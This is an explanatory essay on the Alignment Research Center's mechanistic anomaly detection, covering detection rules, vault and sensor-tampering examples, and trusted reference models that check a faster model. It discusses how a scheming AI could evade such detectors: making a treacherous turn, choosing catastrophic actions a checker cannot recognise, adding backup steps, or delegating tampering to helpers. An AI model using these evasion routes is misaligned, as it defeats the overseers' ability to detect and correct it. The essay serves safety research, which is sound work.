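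Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he thought nobody had ever produced very faithful explanations of anything but toy models, and that he expected interpretability research to remain unable to. This is less of a problem for ARC's plan because a detector could use explanations that no person understands, but someone or something still has to find them. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that finding them is impossible, by his method or any other.

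### The decision rule

Suppose someone has solved these problems and has an explanation of why the diamond so often appears safe. The explanation will probably contain many reasons, and one of them may be tampering, because a few cases of tampering could have slipped into the trusted examples unnoticed. Christiano's rule is meant to work even if nobody can tell which reasons are bad.

In the simplest version, each trusted example in which the diamond appears safe has exactly one reason. The person building the detector then follows these steps:

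1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of those examples that bad reasons could account for. This only requires confidence that bad reasons are rare, which is why people have to prepare the trusted examples carefully.
2. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted examples.
3. For a new input, find the plausibly good set that explains the least of the effect on that input, and use that amount as the score.
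4. Flag the input if the score is low.

The rule takes the minimum as a precaution. If ε is large enough, the set of all truly good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets, although nobody knows which. So if every plausibly good set explains an input, that input must have a good reason behind it.

For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of the trusted examples because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.95% because a defence stopped a thief, and in 0.05% because of tampering. If the builder sets ε to 0.2%, a plausibly good set must explain at least 99.8% of the examples.

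| Reasons in the set | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, theft stopped, tampering | 100% | Yes |
| No attempt, theft stopped | 99.95% | Yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 90.05% | No |
| Theft stopped, tampering | 10% | No |

A single reason explains at most 90%, so only two sets qualify, and both include stopped thefts. When a defence stops a thief on a new input, both sets fully explain the output and the input passes. When the diamond appears safe because of tampering, the set without tampering explains none of the output, so the score is 0 and the detector flags the input. It does so even though the trusted examples included unlabelled tampering.

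If ε were 0.04%, a set would have to explain 99.96%, so the builder could no longer leave out tampering and the detector would miss it. At 10%, "no attempt" would qualify by itself, and the detector would flag every stopped theft. Any value from 0.05% up to just under 9.95% works here, but if stopped thefts had been as rare as tampering, no value would have separated the two.

When each case has only one reason, it is easy to see whether a set explains a new input. For a more realistic explanation, the detector would have to check whether each step still holds. Christiano (2022) illustrates this in *Finding gliders in the game of life* with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Two sensors lie on its path, and the second often fires 100 steps after the first. This happens on 0.01% of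 steps, compared with an expected 0.0001% if the sensors were independent. The explanation is that a glider sometimes forms and meets no obstacle on its way.

One can test whether this explains a new pair of firings by checking whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors 100 steps apart, the readings would be the same but the explanation would fail. Christiano is tentatively optimistic that such a check is possible for heuristic arguments in general, but says this is not obvious.

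In a real network the reasons would also overlap and interact. The general rule therefore replaces sets of reasons with sub-explanations, which include only some of the mechanisms in the full explanation. Xu expects the mechanisms in a network to form a "layered mess" and doubts that anyone could list them one by one.

### How finely to divide the reasons

In the vault example, the rule flags any input whose reason accounted for no more than ε of the effect in training. It still tests for rarity, but of reasons rather than activations. The result therefore depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons, much as a density test depends on the units.

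Someone could exploit this to make the detector flag any input. Suppose a defence stops a thief at 14:07 on a Tuesday. One could split "theft stopped" into "theft stopped at 14:07 on a Tuesday" and "theft stopped at any other time". The first case accounts for far less than 0.2% of the trusted examples, so a plausibly good set can leave it out, and the detector flags the new input. Every input has some rare property, so a rule that allows such splits would flag every input and could not separate anomalies from normal inputs.

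Christiano anticipated this problem and wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. He suggests two ways to ensure this. One is to disregard conditions that an argument adds but never uses. If the guards would have caught the thief at any hour, an argument restricted to other hours still covers the theft at 14:07. The other is to fix one explanation in advance and allow only parts of it, so the time of day cannot appear in a part if it does not appear in the whole. Both ideas are sensible, but they depend on the unfinished work on explanations because they require a formal account of when an argument uses an assumption or what its parts are.

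False alarms can also occur without cherry-picking. Christiano imagines that ε is one in a billion and that the diamond's stability has a billion equally common causes, perhaps different kinds of object permanence. An explanation can omit any one of them and still account for 1 − ε of the effect. If the diamond stays put because of cause number 79,927,168, the rule flags this just as it would flag tampering. The same is true of every other ordinary case.

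His first answer is to make ε smaller, which requires tampering to account for less than a billionth of the trusted examples. Alternatively, the AI could propose many plans whose reasons follow roughly the same distribution as in training. An explanation that omits one kind of object permanence would then leave only about a billionth of the plans unexplained, while one that omits tampering would leave a whole batch of tampering plans unexplained.

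Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable. This is plausible if a few large reasons dominate, but less plausible if the explanation is very detailed. In the vault example, dividing "no attempt" into 1,000 equal kinds would give each a share of 0.09%, which is below the ε of 0.2%. The detector would then flag every night without an attempt.

More general explanations would help. In the interview, Filan mentions a ball rolling down a ramp without friction. Conservation of energy gives its speed at the bottom whatever the shape of the ramp, so a single argument covers many different paths. A detector would need explanations about this general, which apply to ramps of different shapes but not to a case where somebody carried the ball down and gave it a push.

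### For the normal reason, for any reason

The owner of the vault doesn't much care how the diamond stays safe. If a robber turns up for the first time, building a wall would be an acceptable new solution, but faking the camera footage would not. Xu's aim is for the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, though it may be in the room for any reason.

Xu's proposal uses two sensors, a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases and each sensor reports it in half of them. Both sensors report it in 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the diamond causes both readings. Xu wants to use this shared cause to identify the diamond without specifying how it came to be there.

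He gives an example with five levers, each costing $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register one. Tampering costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors would choose tampering. If there were no robbers in training, the basic rule would flag both plans.

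Under the amended rule, a sub-explanation must still account for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in training, and it must also explain why each sensor reports a diamond on the new input. The detector flags the input if it finds a sub-explanation that meets both conditions but fails to explain why the sensors agree.

For the wall, the sub-explanation has to include "the wall stops the robber, so the diamond is safe", because otherwise it could not explain either sensor's reading. It also has to include "a safe diamond makes the sensors agree", because that explains their agreement in training. Together these explain the agreement on the new input, so the detector does not flag the wall. For the tampering plan, the sub-explanation can include the fourth lever's effect on the camera and the fifth lever's effect on the scale. But simultaneous faults were so rare in training that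 it can leave out their contribution to the agreement. It then fails to explain why the sensors agree on the new input, so the detector flags the plan.

Filan noticed that this seems odd, because if the camera reports a diamond and the scale does too, it follows that both do, so an explanation that covers each reading should also cover the pair. Xu replies that an explanation of this kind need not draw every logical consequence of its parts. In Christiano's version, the explanation tracks how much quantities vary and how they vary together, and it can include the effect of tampering on each sensor while omitting its effect on the correlation between them. But a correlation is a property of many cases, and Christiano admits that it is unclear what it means to explain one on a single input.

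Filan also objected that a capable AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe could be a shared cause of both readings. Xu answered that a wish does not explain the readings in enough detail, because the AI still has to do something specific to each sensor, but he called this part of the subject confusing.

Christiano thought the amended rule looked plausible for the simple kinds of explanation that ARC was then studying. Whether it works more generally depends on how explanations behave, so in 2022 he had mostly set it aside until that was clearer. The following year, Xu told Filan that the whole approach would most likely fail, but that if it worked at all, it would probably work in new situations too.

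## New but harmless events, and harmful acts done for the usual reason

The decision rule worked in the vault example partly because stopped thefts were fairly common, at 9.95% of the trusted examples. Suppose instead that hardly any thieves came while people were collecting the examples. The diamond appears safe in 99.85% of them because nobody tried to steal it, in 0.1% because a defence stopped a thief, and in 0.05% because of tampering. The builder keeps ε at 0.2%, so a plausibly good set of reasons must still explain at least 99.8% of the examples.

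| Reasons in the set | Share explained | Plausibly good? | Explains a new stopped theft? | Explains new tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt, theft stopped, tampering | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No attempt, theft stopped | 99.95% | Yes | Yes | No |
| No attempt, tampering | 99.9% | Yes | No | Yes |
| No attempt | 99.85% | Yes | No | No |

"No attempt" now qualifies by itself. It explains nothing about a night when a defence stops a thief, so that night scores 0 and the detector flags it. Tampering also scores 0, so the rule does not distinguish a real defence from a faked picture.

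The rule could still work with a smaller ε. If ε is 0.07%, a set must explain 99.93% of the examples, and every set that does so includes stopped thefts. But only values from 0.05% up to just under 0.1% work, so the builder would have to know how common unnoticed tampering was to within a factor of two. If no thief had come, no value of ε would work.

In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano worries that anomaly detection may work too well and flag a creative new defence as readily as sensor tampering. He considers this problem more severe than false alarms on ordinary cases. He also points out that such a detector would still let the AI carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the same mechanism as before.

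How much this matters depends on how often people want an AI to do something new. Vaniver argued in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post that the important cases are typically ones where they do. If an AI designs the first safe cure for a cancer, there are no earlier cures to compare it with, so it can't work "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but needn't be healthy for the normal reason. He was less confident in his strategy for separating the appearance of health from health itself than in the choice of problem.

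### Nanobots and drilling machines

David Matolcsi, who formerly worked on ARC's theoretical research, gives a more extreme example of harmless novelty, meaning something acceptable that the trusted examples don't contain. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault, though no nanobots appear in the trusted examples. The AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's nanobots after they grab the diamond. The diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition will count this as the usual explanation while still counting sensor tampering as an anomaly.

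The example is hard because the nanobots disturb the diamond violently before it returns to its place, much like the robber who swaps it for a perfect replica. If the normal explanation is that nothing disturbed the diamond, it fails for both the rescue and the theft.

According to Matolcsi, the rest of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) agreed that a detector based only on examples would raise false alarms in cases like this. He expected false alarms constantly, for instance whenever a robber used a somewhat different type of drilling machine, while others expected them only for more outlandish events. He wasn't sure that this was a real disagreement, since nobody had a working algorithm or even an idea of what one would look like. ARC needed a solution either way, because it wanted a method that works in the worst case. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that Matolcsi's posts leave out much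 of what ARC now considers central, so his account is best read as describing its earlier plans.

The more optimistic view is based on how often networks handle new inputs sensibly, even though every input is new in some way. Xu told Filan that this is presumably because a network learns forms of reasoning that apply to many cases, and he hopes an explanation would identify these as mechanisms. His example is an AI journalist that encounters its first coup. The detector should not flag the AI for reporting what its cameras show, as it always has, but should flag it for making up a story because it favours one side.

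Filan wasn't convinced, and asked about an AI that commands the army facing the coup. It has never had to consider what to do when part of its own army rebels, so it may be applying very general principles, but to a new problem. Whether the detector flags it depends on how generally one describes its reasoning. The same is true of the drilling machine, because the description "the defence stopped the intruder" covers a new drill but "the door withstood this kind of drill" does not.

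### A treacherous turn for the usual reason

General descriptions of a model's reasoning reduce false alarms, but they can also make a treacherous turn count as normal. Filan gives the example of someone learning chess, who is using the same reasoning as in other board games only if we describe that reasoning at a very high level. At that level, a model that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing as before when it takes over.

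Matolcsi raises this as an objection to ARC's plan. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and it turns on its supervisors for the same reason. The detector misses the attack if "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include gaining power. Matolcsi expects that a definition narrow enough to exclude the attack would also flag a lot of harmless novelty. He allows that a definition in between may work, but says he never understood why ARC believed one must exist.

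Christiano answers that honest and treacherous behaviour vary through different mechanisms, even if the same goal lies behind both. For example, suppose a model that wants power predicts how many people will walk through a doorway, and its answers in training range from 0 to 40. Its answers differ because its beliefs about the doorway differ and it always decides to report them. Its wish for power doesn't explain the difference, since it is equally present when the model answers 3 and when it answers 37. If the model expects 37 guards during a robot rebellion but answers 0 to help the robots, the answer of 0 has a source that played no part in training, because its belief would have led it to answer 37.

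This is a good answer to the claim that a broad reason would hide the attack, because Christiano's definition concerns why the output differs from its average, and a motive that never changes can't explain that difference. A sufficient explanation would also have to include why honesty served the model's aims in training, and that reason no longer holds when the model attacks.

Matolcsi adds that a scheming model might already have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions during training, so its attack would not be entirely new. The ε rule offers some protection against this. If strategic lies account for 0.01% of the effect on the trusted examples, an ε of 0.2% still lets a sub-explanation leave them out. If they account for 1%, the builder must raise ε above 1%, and the detector will then also flag harmless events that account for less than ε.

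The main drawback of relying on narrow reasons is therefore false alarms. In the interview, Xu proposed that a detector might always flag a quantity that stayed constant throughout training and then changed. This would catch the model that checks whether it is day 50 yet. But, as Xu acknowledged, it would also catch a harmless model that only saw dates before 2023 in training and now reads one from 2024. A meteor heading for Earth would be an even harder case, because an AI that built a way to deflect it and an AI that used the distraction to start a rebellion would both be doing something that never happened in training.

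### Two reasons that a detector cannot tell apart

The argument so far depends on a detector being able to tell two different reasons apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers to explain why this might fail. The Fermat test takes a number n and a smaller number a, raises a to the power n and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. With a = 2, the number 5 passes because 2⁵ = 32 leaves remainder 2, while 6 fails because 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 4.

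A few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass whatever the choice of a. One is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor of 561. Someone who had only the Fermat test could search for a prime with some additional property and find a Carmichael number instead, and nothing in the calculation would show the difference.

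A predictor might work like the Fermat test. It would correctly predict when cameras will show happy people, but nothing in it would distinguish real happy people from a convincing fake. Mathematicians have efficient tests that distinguish Carmichael numbers from primes, but they had to discover them separately. A training process that found the equivalent of the Fermat test might not find the equivalent of one of these better tests.

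For every pair of clearly different mechanisms ARC knew of, there was a known efficient way to tell them apart. But the post gives only about a 20% chance, as a guess, that a general principle strong enough to rule out sensor tampering is true. So even if Christiano is right that honesty and treachery use different mechanisms, a detector could still fail. ARC considered this bad news for other approaches too, because training a model to answer questions honestly won't produce an efficient test for tampering if none exists.

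### Sending everything new to overseers

One way to deal with new but harmless events is to accept the false alarms. In the version Xu described to Filan, the detector keeps a list of the mechanisms it saw in training and flags everything else. People inspect each flagged case, then add its mechanism to the list if it is harmless or retrain the model if it is harmful.

Xu argues that this can work when new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted examples. If the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of attacking on each input, a million trusted examples will almost certainly contain no attacks, so the detector will flag an attack when it comes. Xu also expects a false alarm rate of only about one in a million, because anything much more common would have appeared in the examples.

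That estimate is right for any single new mechanism, but there may be many rare ones. Suppose 50,000 of the million examples each have a mechanism that no other example shares. A new case from the same distribution is about as likely as any of the million to be one of a kind, so roughly 5% of new cases will have a mechanism that is not on the list. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. Collecting more examples would lower the rate, but how quickly depends on how many rare mechanisms there are. Filan made a related point when he said that something will eventually happen that didn't happen in the first million samples.

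Even a 5% rate might be acceptable if people can judge the flagged cases in time. An AI journalist can wait for an editor to read its story about the coup, but an AI commanding an army may not be able to wait for review, and someone has to respond to the meteor before it lands. Xu says the approach suits a world that changes slowly, where the AI doesn't have to take new actions that people don't understand.

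Flagging unfamiliar situations works less well for the vault. When the detector flags a long and incomprehensible plan, the overseers see the same predicted footage of a safe diamond whether or not the plan is honest. They could reject every such plan, but then the AI could never use a new defence against a new kind of thief. Christiano therefore thinks that this approach may be enough for treacherous turns, but that a detector for sensor tampering has to recognise harmless novelty.

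The inspection also has to be better than the model's everyday supervision. Christiano imagines a slow, trusted process, such as a very extensive human evaluation, that is too expensive to run on every case and would be used when the detector flags one. Retraining on the results should make another attack less likely, though one reader of his post worried that it could also select for models that avoid setting off the detector. That risk is smaller if the retraining rewards the correct answer and not a low anomaly score.

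### Where the sensors' causes meet

Christiano's own proposal allows for new defences with a two-sensor rule, which looks at why a camera and a scale agree. He thinks nothing can be done with a single sensor. The guard's action keeps the diamond safe, which in turn produces the picture, and one sensor gives no indication of which step in this chain people care about. With two sensors, we can trace each reading back through its causes until the two chains meet. In the honest cases they meet at the diamond being safe, whether because nobody came or because a defence stopped the thief.

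The rule gives the right answers for the vault that had hardly any thieves. When a defence stops a new thief, "no attempt" is no longer enough by itself, because a sub-explanation must also explain each sensor's reading that night. The sub-explanation therefore has to include the stopped theft, and the defence passes as the wall did. Tampering accounts for only 0.05% of the sensors' agreement in training, so a sub-explanation can still leave that contribution out, and the detector flags the plan.

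The nanobot case is less straightforward. The rescued diamond passes if the model's explanation contains a step like "the diamond is in the vault" that can have new causes. It fails if the explanation depends on the diamond's atoms having stayed undisturbed. But a more permissive step, such as "there is something on the pedestal that looks and weighs like a diamond", would also let through a good fake, because the fake would cause both readings in the same way. More sensors could help distinguish a real diamond from a fake, and Christiano chose two only as the simplest case. The steps in the explanation would still depend on the network.

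Filan asked what would happen if an AI improved the sensors. Suppose two people watch the camera feeds and the AI keeps them healthy and alert. They will probably make fewer mistakes and agree more often, so a harmless improvement changes the correlation the rule relies on.

Xu's answer was to keep humans in charge of upgrades, at least at first. If they added a sixth camera to five existing ones, the detector would initially ignore the new camera. People could then use the five old cameras to find cases where nothing is wrong, and build a new set of trusted examples that includes the sixth camera's footage. This could work if upgrades are gradual, but if all the cameras were replaced at once, nobody could check the new ones. Xu was also unsure how people could ask an AI to design a better camera, because they would have no normal reason to point to.

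### Half-done tampering

ARC's other proposal distinguishes a real diamond from a faked one by why the sensor readings agree. Readings from honest sensors agree because they come from the same world, while readings after tampering agree, as ARC points out, only because someone designed them to. If someone carries out only half of the tampering, the readings should therefore disagree. Matolcsi calls this the fragility of sensor tampering.

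Xu's example has five levers, three for the wall and one for fooling each sensor. Leaving out any part of the wall lets the robber take the diamond, but the sensors still agree, because both show that it is gone. If the AI carries out only the camera half of the tampering plan, the camera shows a diamond while the scale registers nothing. A detector could therefore use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only part of a plan, and flag any plan for which some part makes the sensors disagree.

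This would allow the wall and probably many other new defences, because it doesn't compare them with earlier ones. It wouldn't help against a treacherous turn in which the model doesn't need to fool the sensors, for example because it expects to win before anyone can react. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might be useful in some cases, but he has four objections.

Matolcsi's most basic objection is that nobody knows how to do it, or why ARC's explanations would help. Deleting half the sentences from a plan in English is easy, but the AI's plan may be in an internal code that humans can't read. He expects that crude deletions would still sometimes reveal contradictions. Adding random noise to the AI's activations might also reveal them. He considers such experiments very promising, but they don't need a formal theory of explanation, and he suspects that ARC added the idea after realising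 that its original plan could not handle new situations. This last objection is more to the proposal's place in ARC's programme than to the proposal itself.

The time needed to test every subset of a plan's actions is a smaller problem. A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ subsets, far too many to check. Matolcsi isn't very worried, because an efficient search could probably find the contradictions. If one action fools the camera and another fools the scale, deleting half the plan's actions at random has a 50% chance of removing exactly one of the two. The chance that 20 such deletions all fail is about one in a million. If fooling each sensor takes many steps, deleting one action at a time would work better. A plan with backup actions for every step would be harder to catch, so a fast search isn't guaranteed to work against an AI that expects it.

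A harder case is an AI that pays someone else to tamper with the sensors, or builds another AI to do it. If it pays the helpers, they make every sensor show that the diamond is still there. If it doesn't, they do nothing, and all the sensors show that the diamond is gone. Either way the sensors match, so no part of the AI's own plan produces a contradiction.

The suggested reply is to delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works. The explanation might include the facts that the helpers will fool the camera and that they will fool the scale, and deleting either one would make the sensors disagree. Matolcsi says he never understood how this would work. The explanation of an honest defence relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would still make sense without them. He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the proposal.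 Another difficulty is that the AI may represent its helpers only as people who will do whatever they are paid to do, a teleological explanation that applies equally to hired guards and hired forgers.

ARC argues against abandoning an approach too early because of cases like this. People can closely supervise an AI's actions for signs that it is delegating the tampering, and an outside agent still has to do something deliberate to fool the sensors. These are reasonable precautions, but they are separate from the fragility test and become harder to apply if the AI legitimately delegates a lot of its work. In 2026, ARC held that its methods could not guarantee the good behaviour of any AI systems that an aligned AI might build.

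In Matolcsi's remaining objection, a robber tries to steal the diamond and to make both the camera and the scale report that it is still there. An honest AI guards the diamond, the camera and the scale. Without the actions that guard the diamond and the scale, the robber takes the diamond, the camera correctly shows an empty pedestal, and the scale still registers a diamond because the robber has tampered with it. The sensors disagree, so the detector flags the honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness, and Matolcsi reports that ARC had no proposed solution. A better search would only find the disagreement faster, because it is a real consequence of carrying out part of an honest plan.

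## Defining anomalies by disagreement with a trusted reference model

Nothing like a nanobot rescue or a new drilling machine happened while people were collecting the trusted examples, so those examples cannot be used to determine whether either is acceptable. ARC therefore often works on an easier version of the problem, in which a second model can determine this for any input, but only slowly.

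This second model is the reference model, T. People already trust it, and it reasons at length before it replies, perhaps writing out thousands of words. Developers then use a kind of training called distillation to teach a faster and more capable model, U, to give the same answers without the long reasoning. The worry is that U might make a treacherous turn once deployed.

In this setting, an input x is anomalous exactly when U(x) ≠ T(x). Safe distillation is the task of detecting such inputs in about the time U takes to run, which rules out running T.

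This may be possible because U has learned to solve the same problems as T. If U can work out T's answer and decides to give a different one, it has probably computed T's answer along the way, and a detector might find it among U's activations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* describes semi-formally how heuristic arguments could do this:

1. Find a set of arguments, Π, that explains why U and T give similar answers on the training inputs. In symbols, the estimate of the average squared difference ‖U(x) − T(x)‖² should be low given Π.
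2. Run U on a new input x* and record its activations.
3. Estimate T(x*) from Π and those activations.
4. Compare the estimate with U's actual answer.

Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and U answers 1. Suppose also that the two models agreed in training because both compute the diamond's location. If U's activations represent the diamond as being in the vault, the estimate of T's answer might be 0.98. If they represent it as being in a van outside, the estimate might be 0.03, and the detector would flag the input. Nobody has a satisfactory heuristic estimator, so these steps describe a goal rather than a working algorithm.

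### Settling the hard cases

This definition resolves the nanobot rescue case. Suppose we ask both models whether the diamond will be in the vault tomorrow. Given as much reasoning time as it needs, T concludes that the diamond falls back into place and answers yes. If U also answers yes, the input is not anomalous, however strange the events were. If a plan instead puts a screen in front of the camera and removes the diamond, T answers no, so the input is anomalous if U answers yes.

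Defining anomalies by disagreement with a trusted model T avoids having to choose units for the activations, decide how finely to divide the reasons for an output, or make sure that the trusted examples include enough cases with thieves. It also provides labels, though each one requires running T. To measure a detector's false positive rate, we can run T on a sample of inputs and count how often the detector flags a case where the two models agree. Measuring how many anomalies it misses is harder if anomalies are rare, because the sample may not contain any.

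Someone still has to choose T and the question. If the question were whether the camera will show a diamond, both models would correctly answer yes for the screen, and the tampering would go undetected.

### A reference model that judges actions

T can also judge U's proposed action instead of producing its own answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. A catastrophe detector, C, then outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. An input x is anomalous in this version when C(U(x)) = 1. A catastrophe here is something that must never happen in the real world, such as the destruction of all life. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but does not count.

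ARC's default picture of C is a trusted AI system that is weaker than the one it checks but has more time, so it can go through each part of the action in detail. It can ask the stronger system what each part is for, check the answers for inconsistencies, and test them with its own experiments. It can also be cautious and flag any part it doesn't understand.

In the vault example, if C is cautious and flags every part of a plan that it doesn't understand, it will flag an unfamiliar but honest defence, which is the same false alarm that the reference model was supposed to prevent.

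Safe distillation is a special case of this arrangement. If only one answer to each question is safe, C can work out T's answer and output 1 whenever U's answer differs. In general, though, C can accept many different actions as harmless.

### What has to be true of T

The definition is useful only if T is trustworthy and can match U given enough time, and if each question has one right answer. The table shows how the definition applies to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

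| Case | Truth | T | U | Anomalous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U correctly reports an unusual rescue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| U lies about a theft | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| T makes an honest mistake and U does not | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief's trick fools both models | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| U has put a screen in front of the camera but has not yet moved the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

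**T is trustworthy.** A weaker model may be easier to trust because it is less able to plan a deception. But the definition lets T reason for a very long time, perhaps with many copies debating one another. Evidence that T behaves well in short conversations may not show that it would behave well under these conditions.

An honest T can also be wrong. Suppose T makes a mistake on one input in 10,000 and U gets those inputs right. Over 100 million inputs, the models disagree 10,000 times. If U also deliberately gives a harmful answer on 10 other inputs, a perfect detector of disagreement flags 10,010 cases, and only about one in a thousand is an attack. U's honest mistakes would add more false alarms. Rerunning T for longer on the flagged cases could remove some of these.

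T's consistent mistakes cause the opposite problem. Developers train U to give T's answers, so U may learn to repeat those mistakes, and the definition then counts them as normal because the two models agree.

The definition also assumes that T gives the same output for the same input every time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so T might output yes on one run and no on the next. T's operators would have to fix the random choices in advance or take the majority answer from several runs.

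**T can match U if it has enough time.** Researchers disagree about how much thinking for longer improves a model's capabilities. Extra time helps with a long calculation, but it doesn't help much if the answer depends on a fact about an obscure chemical that U learned in training and T didn't. T would have to look the fact up or run an experiment. If it can't, the two models might disagree because T lacks the fact, and the operators would learn nothing about U's intentions from that disagreement.

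Judging an action can be easier than finding one. For example, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Harmful plans may be harder to check. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes two ways C could miss them. If C recognises only a small share of catastrophic actions, it could still help to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one, because the deceptive model would trigger it more often. But if C has no chance of recognising some kind of catastrophic action, and the stronger model knows this, that model can choose those actions and appear harmless.

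People who supervise AI systems face a similar limit. In his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano writes that even people who are optimistic about research on monitoring and controlling AI systems typically expect it to break down once humans relying on untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even when it's pointed out to them. A reliable T would be most valuable at that point because they could trust its advice, but only if it could still follow what U was doing.

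**The definition assumes that each input has only one right answer.** Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts a list, and T and U write programs that use different methods but both work perfectly. The definition counts the input as anomalous because the outputs differ. It would do the same for almost every request for code, an essay or an engineering plan.

One could measure the distance between the two answers and ignore small differences. The semi-formal version above measures distance, assuming for simplicity that the outputs are vectors, or lists of numbers. This approach requires choosing a scale and a threshold, as with rare activations. Distance can also be misleading, because two harmless programs may share almost no lines, and changing "<" to "<=" in one of them may open a security hole.

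The usual solution is to consider only yes-or-no tasks, where we can reasonably expect training to make U agree with T almost always. Open-ended tasks then need the version in which T judges the action. U can propose any plan, and the yes-or-no question is whether that plan would be catastrophic.

### Agreement for a bad reason

Even with a perfect T, this definition leaves out one kind of case that ARC's earlier definition was meant to include. In the last row of the table, U has already put up the screen but the diamond hasn't moved. Both models give the correct answer, that the diamond is in the vault, so the input is normal by this definition, although the screen would hide a theft the next day. Asking whether anyone has interfered with the camera would expose the plan, but someone has to think of that question first.

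The classifier with the hidden checkerboard response is another example. If a picture contains both the checkerboard and an airplane, T and the classifier both answer "airplane", but for different reasons. A detector that looks for unusual reasons should flag this picture, while one that looks for disagreement with T should not.

This is a real loss if the aim is to discover a model's hidden response before it does harm. It matters less if the aim is to stop harmful outputs one at a time, because an answer can be right even if the model gave it for a bad reason. A model that plans to attack on day 50 doesn't disagree with the reference model on days 1 to 49, so the detector has to catch it on day 50.

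U's bad reasons are harder to ignore when T only judges actions, since U may choose an action precisely because T will misjudge it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore planned to strengthen an imperfect C with mechanistic anomaly detection, which it hopes can distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that the model selected to look harmless. This would again require a formal account of reasons, which the reference model was supposed to make unnecessary.

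### Why not run T every time?

The simplest objection to safe distillation is that people could run T on every input. Suppose U takes one second per input and T takes 20 minutes. For 100 million inputs, U needs about 28,000 hours of computing and T about 33 million. Anyone with enough computing to do that for a yes-or-no task could use T's answers and wouldn't need U.

The case for running T every time is stronger when U proposes actions that T could not have generated and T only has to check them. ARC assumes that developers can use C during training but that using it to filter every output afterwards is impractical. If C were as fast as the model and needed no more compute, developers could use it as the filter, which would solve the problem.

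Another obstacle, which the Alignment Research Center points out, is that blocking an output could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe alternative. If an AI is managing a failing power grid, for example, leaving the grid without instructions for 20 minutes may do as much damage as sending it a bad instruction.

### Why not check at random?

T could instead check a small random sample. Suppose U defects on 10 of 100 million inputs and T can check one in a thousand, or 100,000 inputs. T would catch an average of 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 defections, so its chance of catching at least one is about 1%.

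T would have to check about 6.7% of the inputs, or 6.7 million, to have an even chance of catching at least one defection, and about 26 million to have a 95% chance. Most of the defections would still go unchecked, so this checking wouldn't help if a single one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

If a model misbehaves with probability p, finding an example by sampling takes on the order of 1/p samples, or about ten million when p is one in ten million. The Alignment Research Center is concerned with probabilities so low that even billions of samples might not include a catastrophe. It treats estimating these probabilities without relying on such examples as a separate problem. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines this problem as estimating the chance that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model under study, when that chance is too low for sampling to detect.

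A rare failure can also become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of random checks on inputs from 2031 would reveal the problem.

Random checks work well for frequent errors. If U answered 1% of inputs incorrectly, the same 100,000 checks would find about 1,000 errors, and developers would have a good estimate of U's error rate.

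T would also catch more defections if it did not have to pick its cases at random. Suppose a fast detector scores all 100 million inputs and T checks the 100,000 most suspicious. If all ten defections are among them, T catches all ten with the same number of checks as the random sample. The detector has to rank the defections in the top thousandth of all inputs, which is still demanding but requires less accuracy than replacing T. It also has to do this before anyone acts on U's answers.

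### Why not use a distilled copy of T?

Another suggestion is to train a small, fast copy of T and compare U with the copy. But U is already a fast model trained to reproduce T's answers. A second model trained the same way may also depart from T on unfamiliar inputs, and nobody can find out where without running T. If developers make the copy small enough to be confident that it isn't scheming, it will probably make more mistakes than U, and those mistakes will cause many of its disagreements with U.

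Two commenters on an online forum discussed a related idea, in which the reference model is a distilled copy, m, of the model being checked, M. An anomaly detector could output M's answer when it is close enough to m's and output nothing otherwise. The first commenter asked why anyone wouldn't just output m's answer every time. That would take less compute, because only m has to run, and it would always give an answer. The detector's only advantage was that M's answers might be better than m's.

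The other commenter agreed that plain distillation seems better if disagreement with the copy is all that counts as an anomaly. But mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to raise fewer false alarms by flagging an output only when M produces it for a different immediate reason, so it could allow larger differences between M and m.

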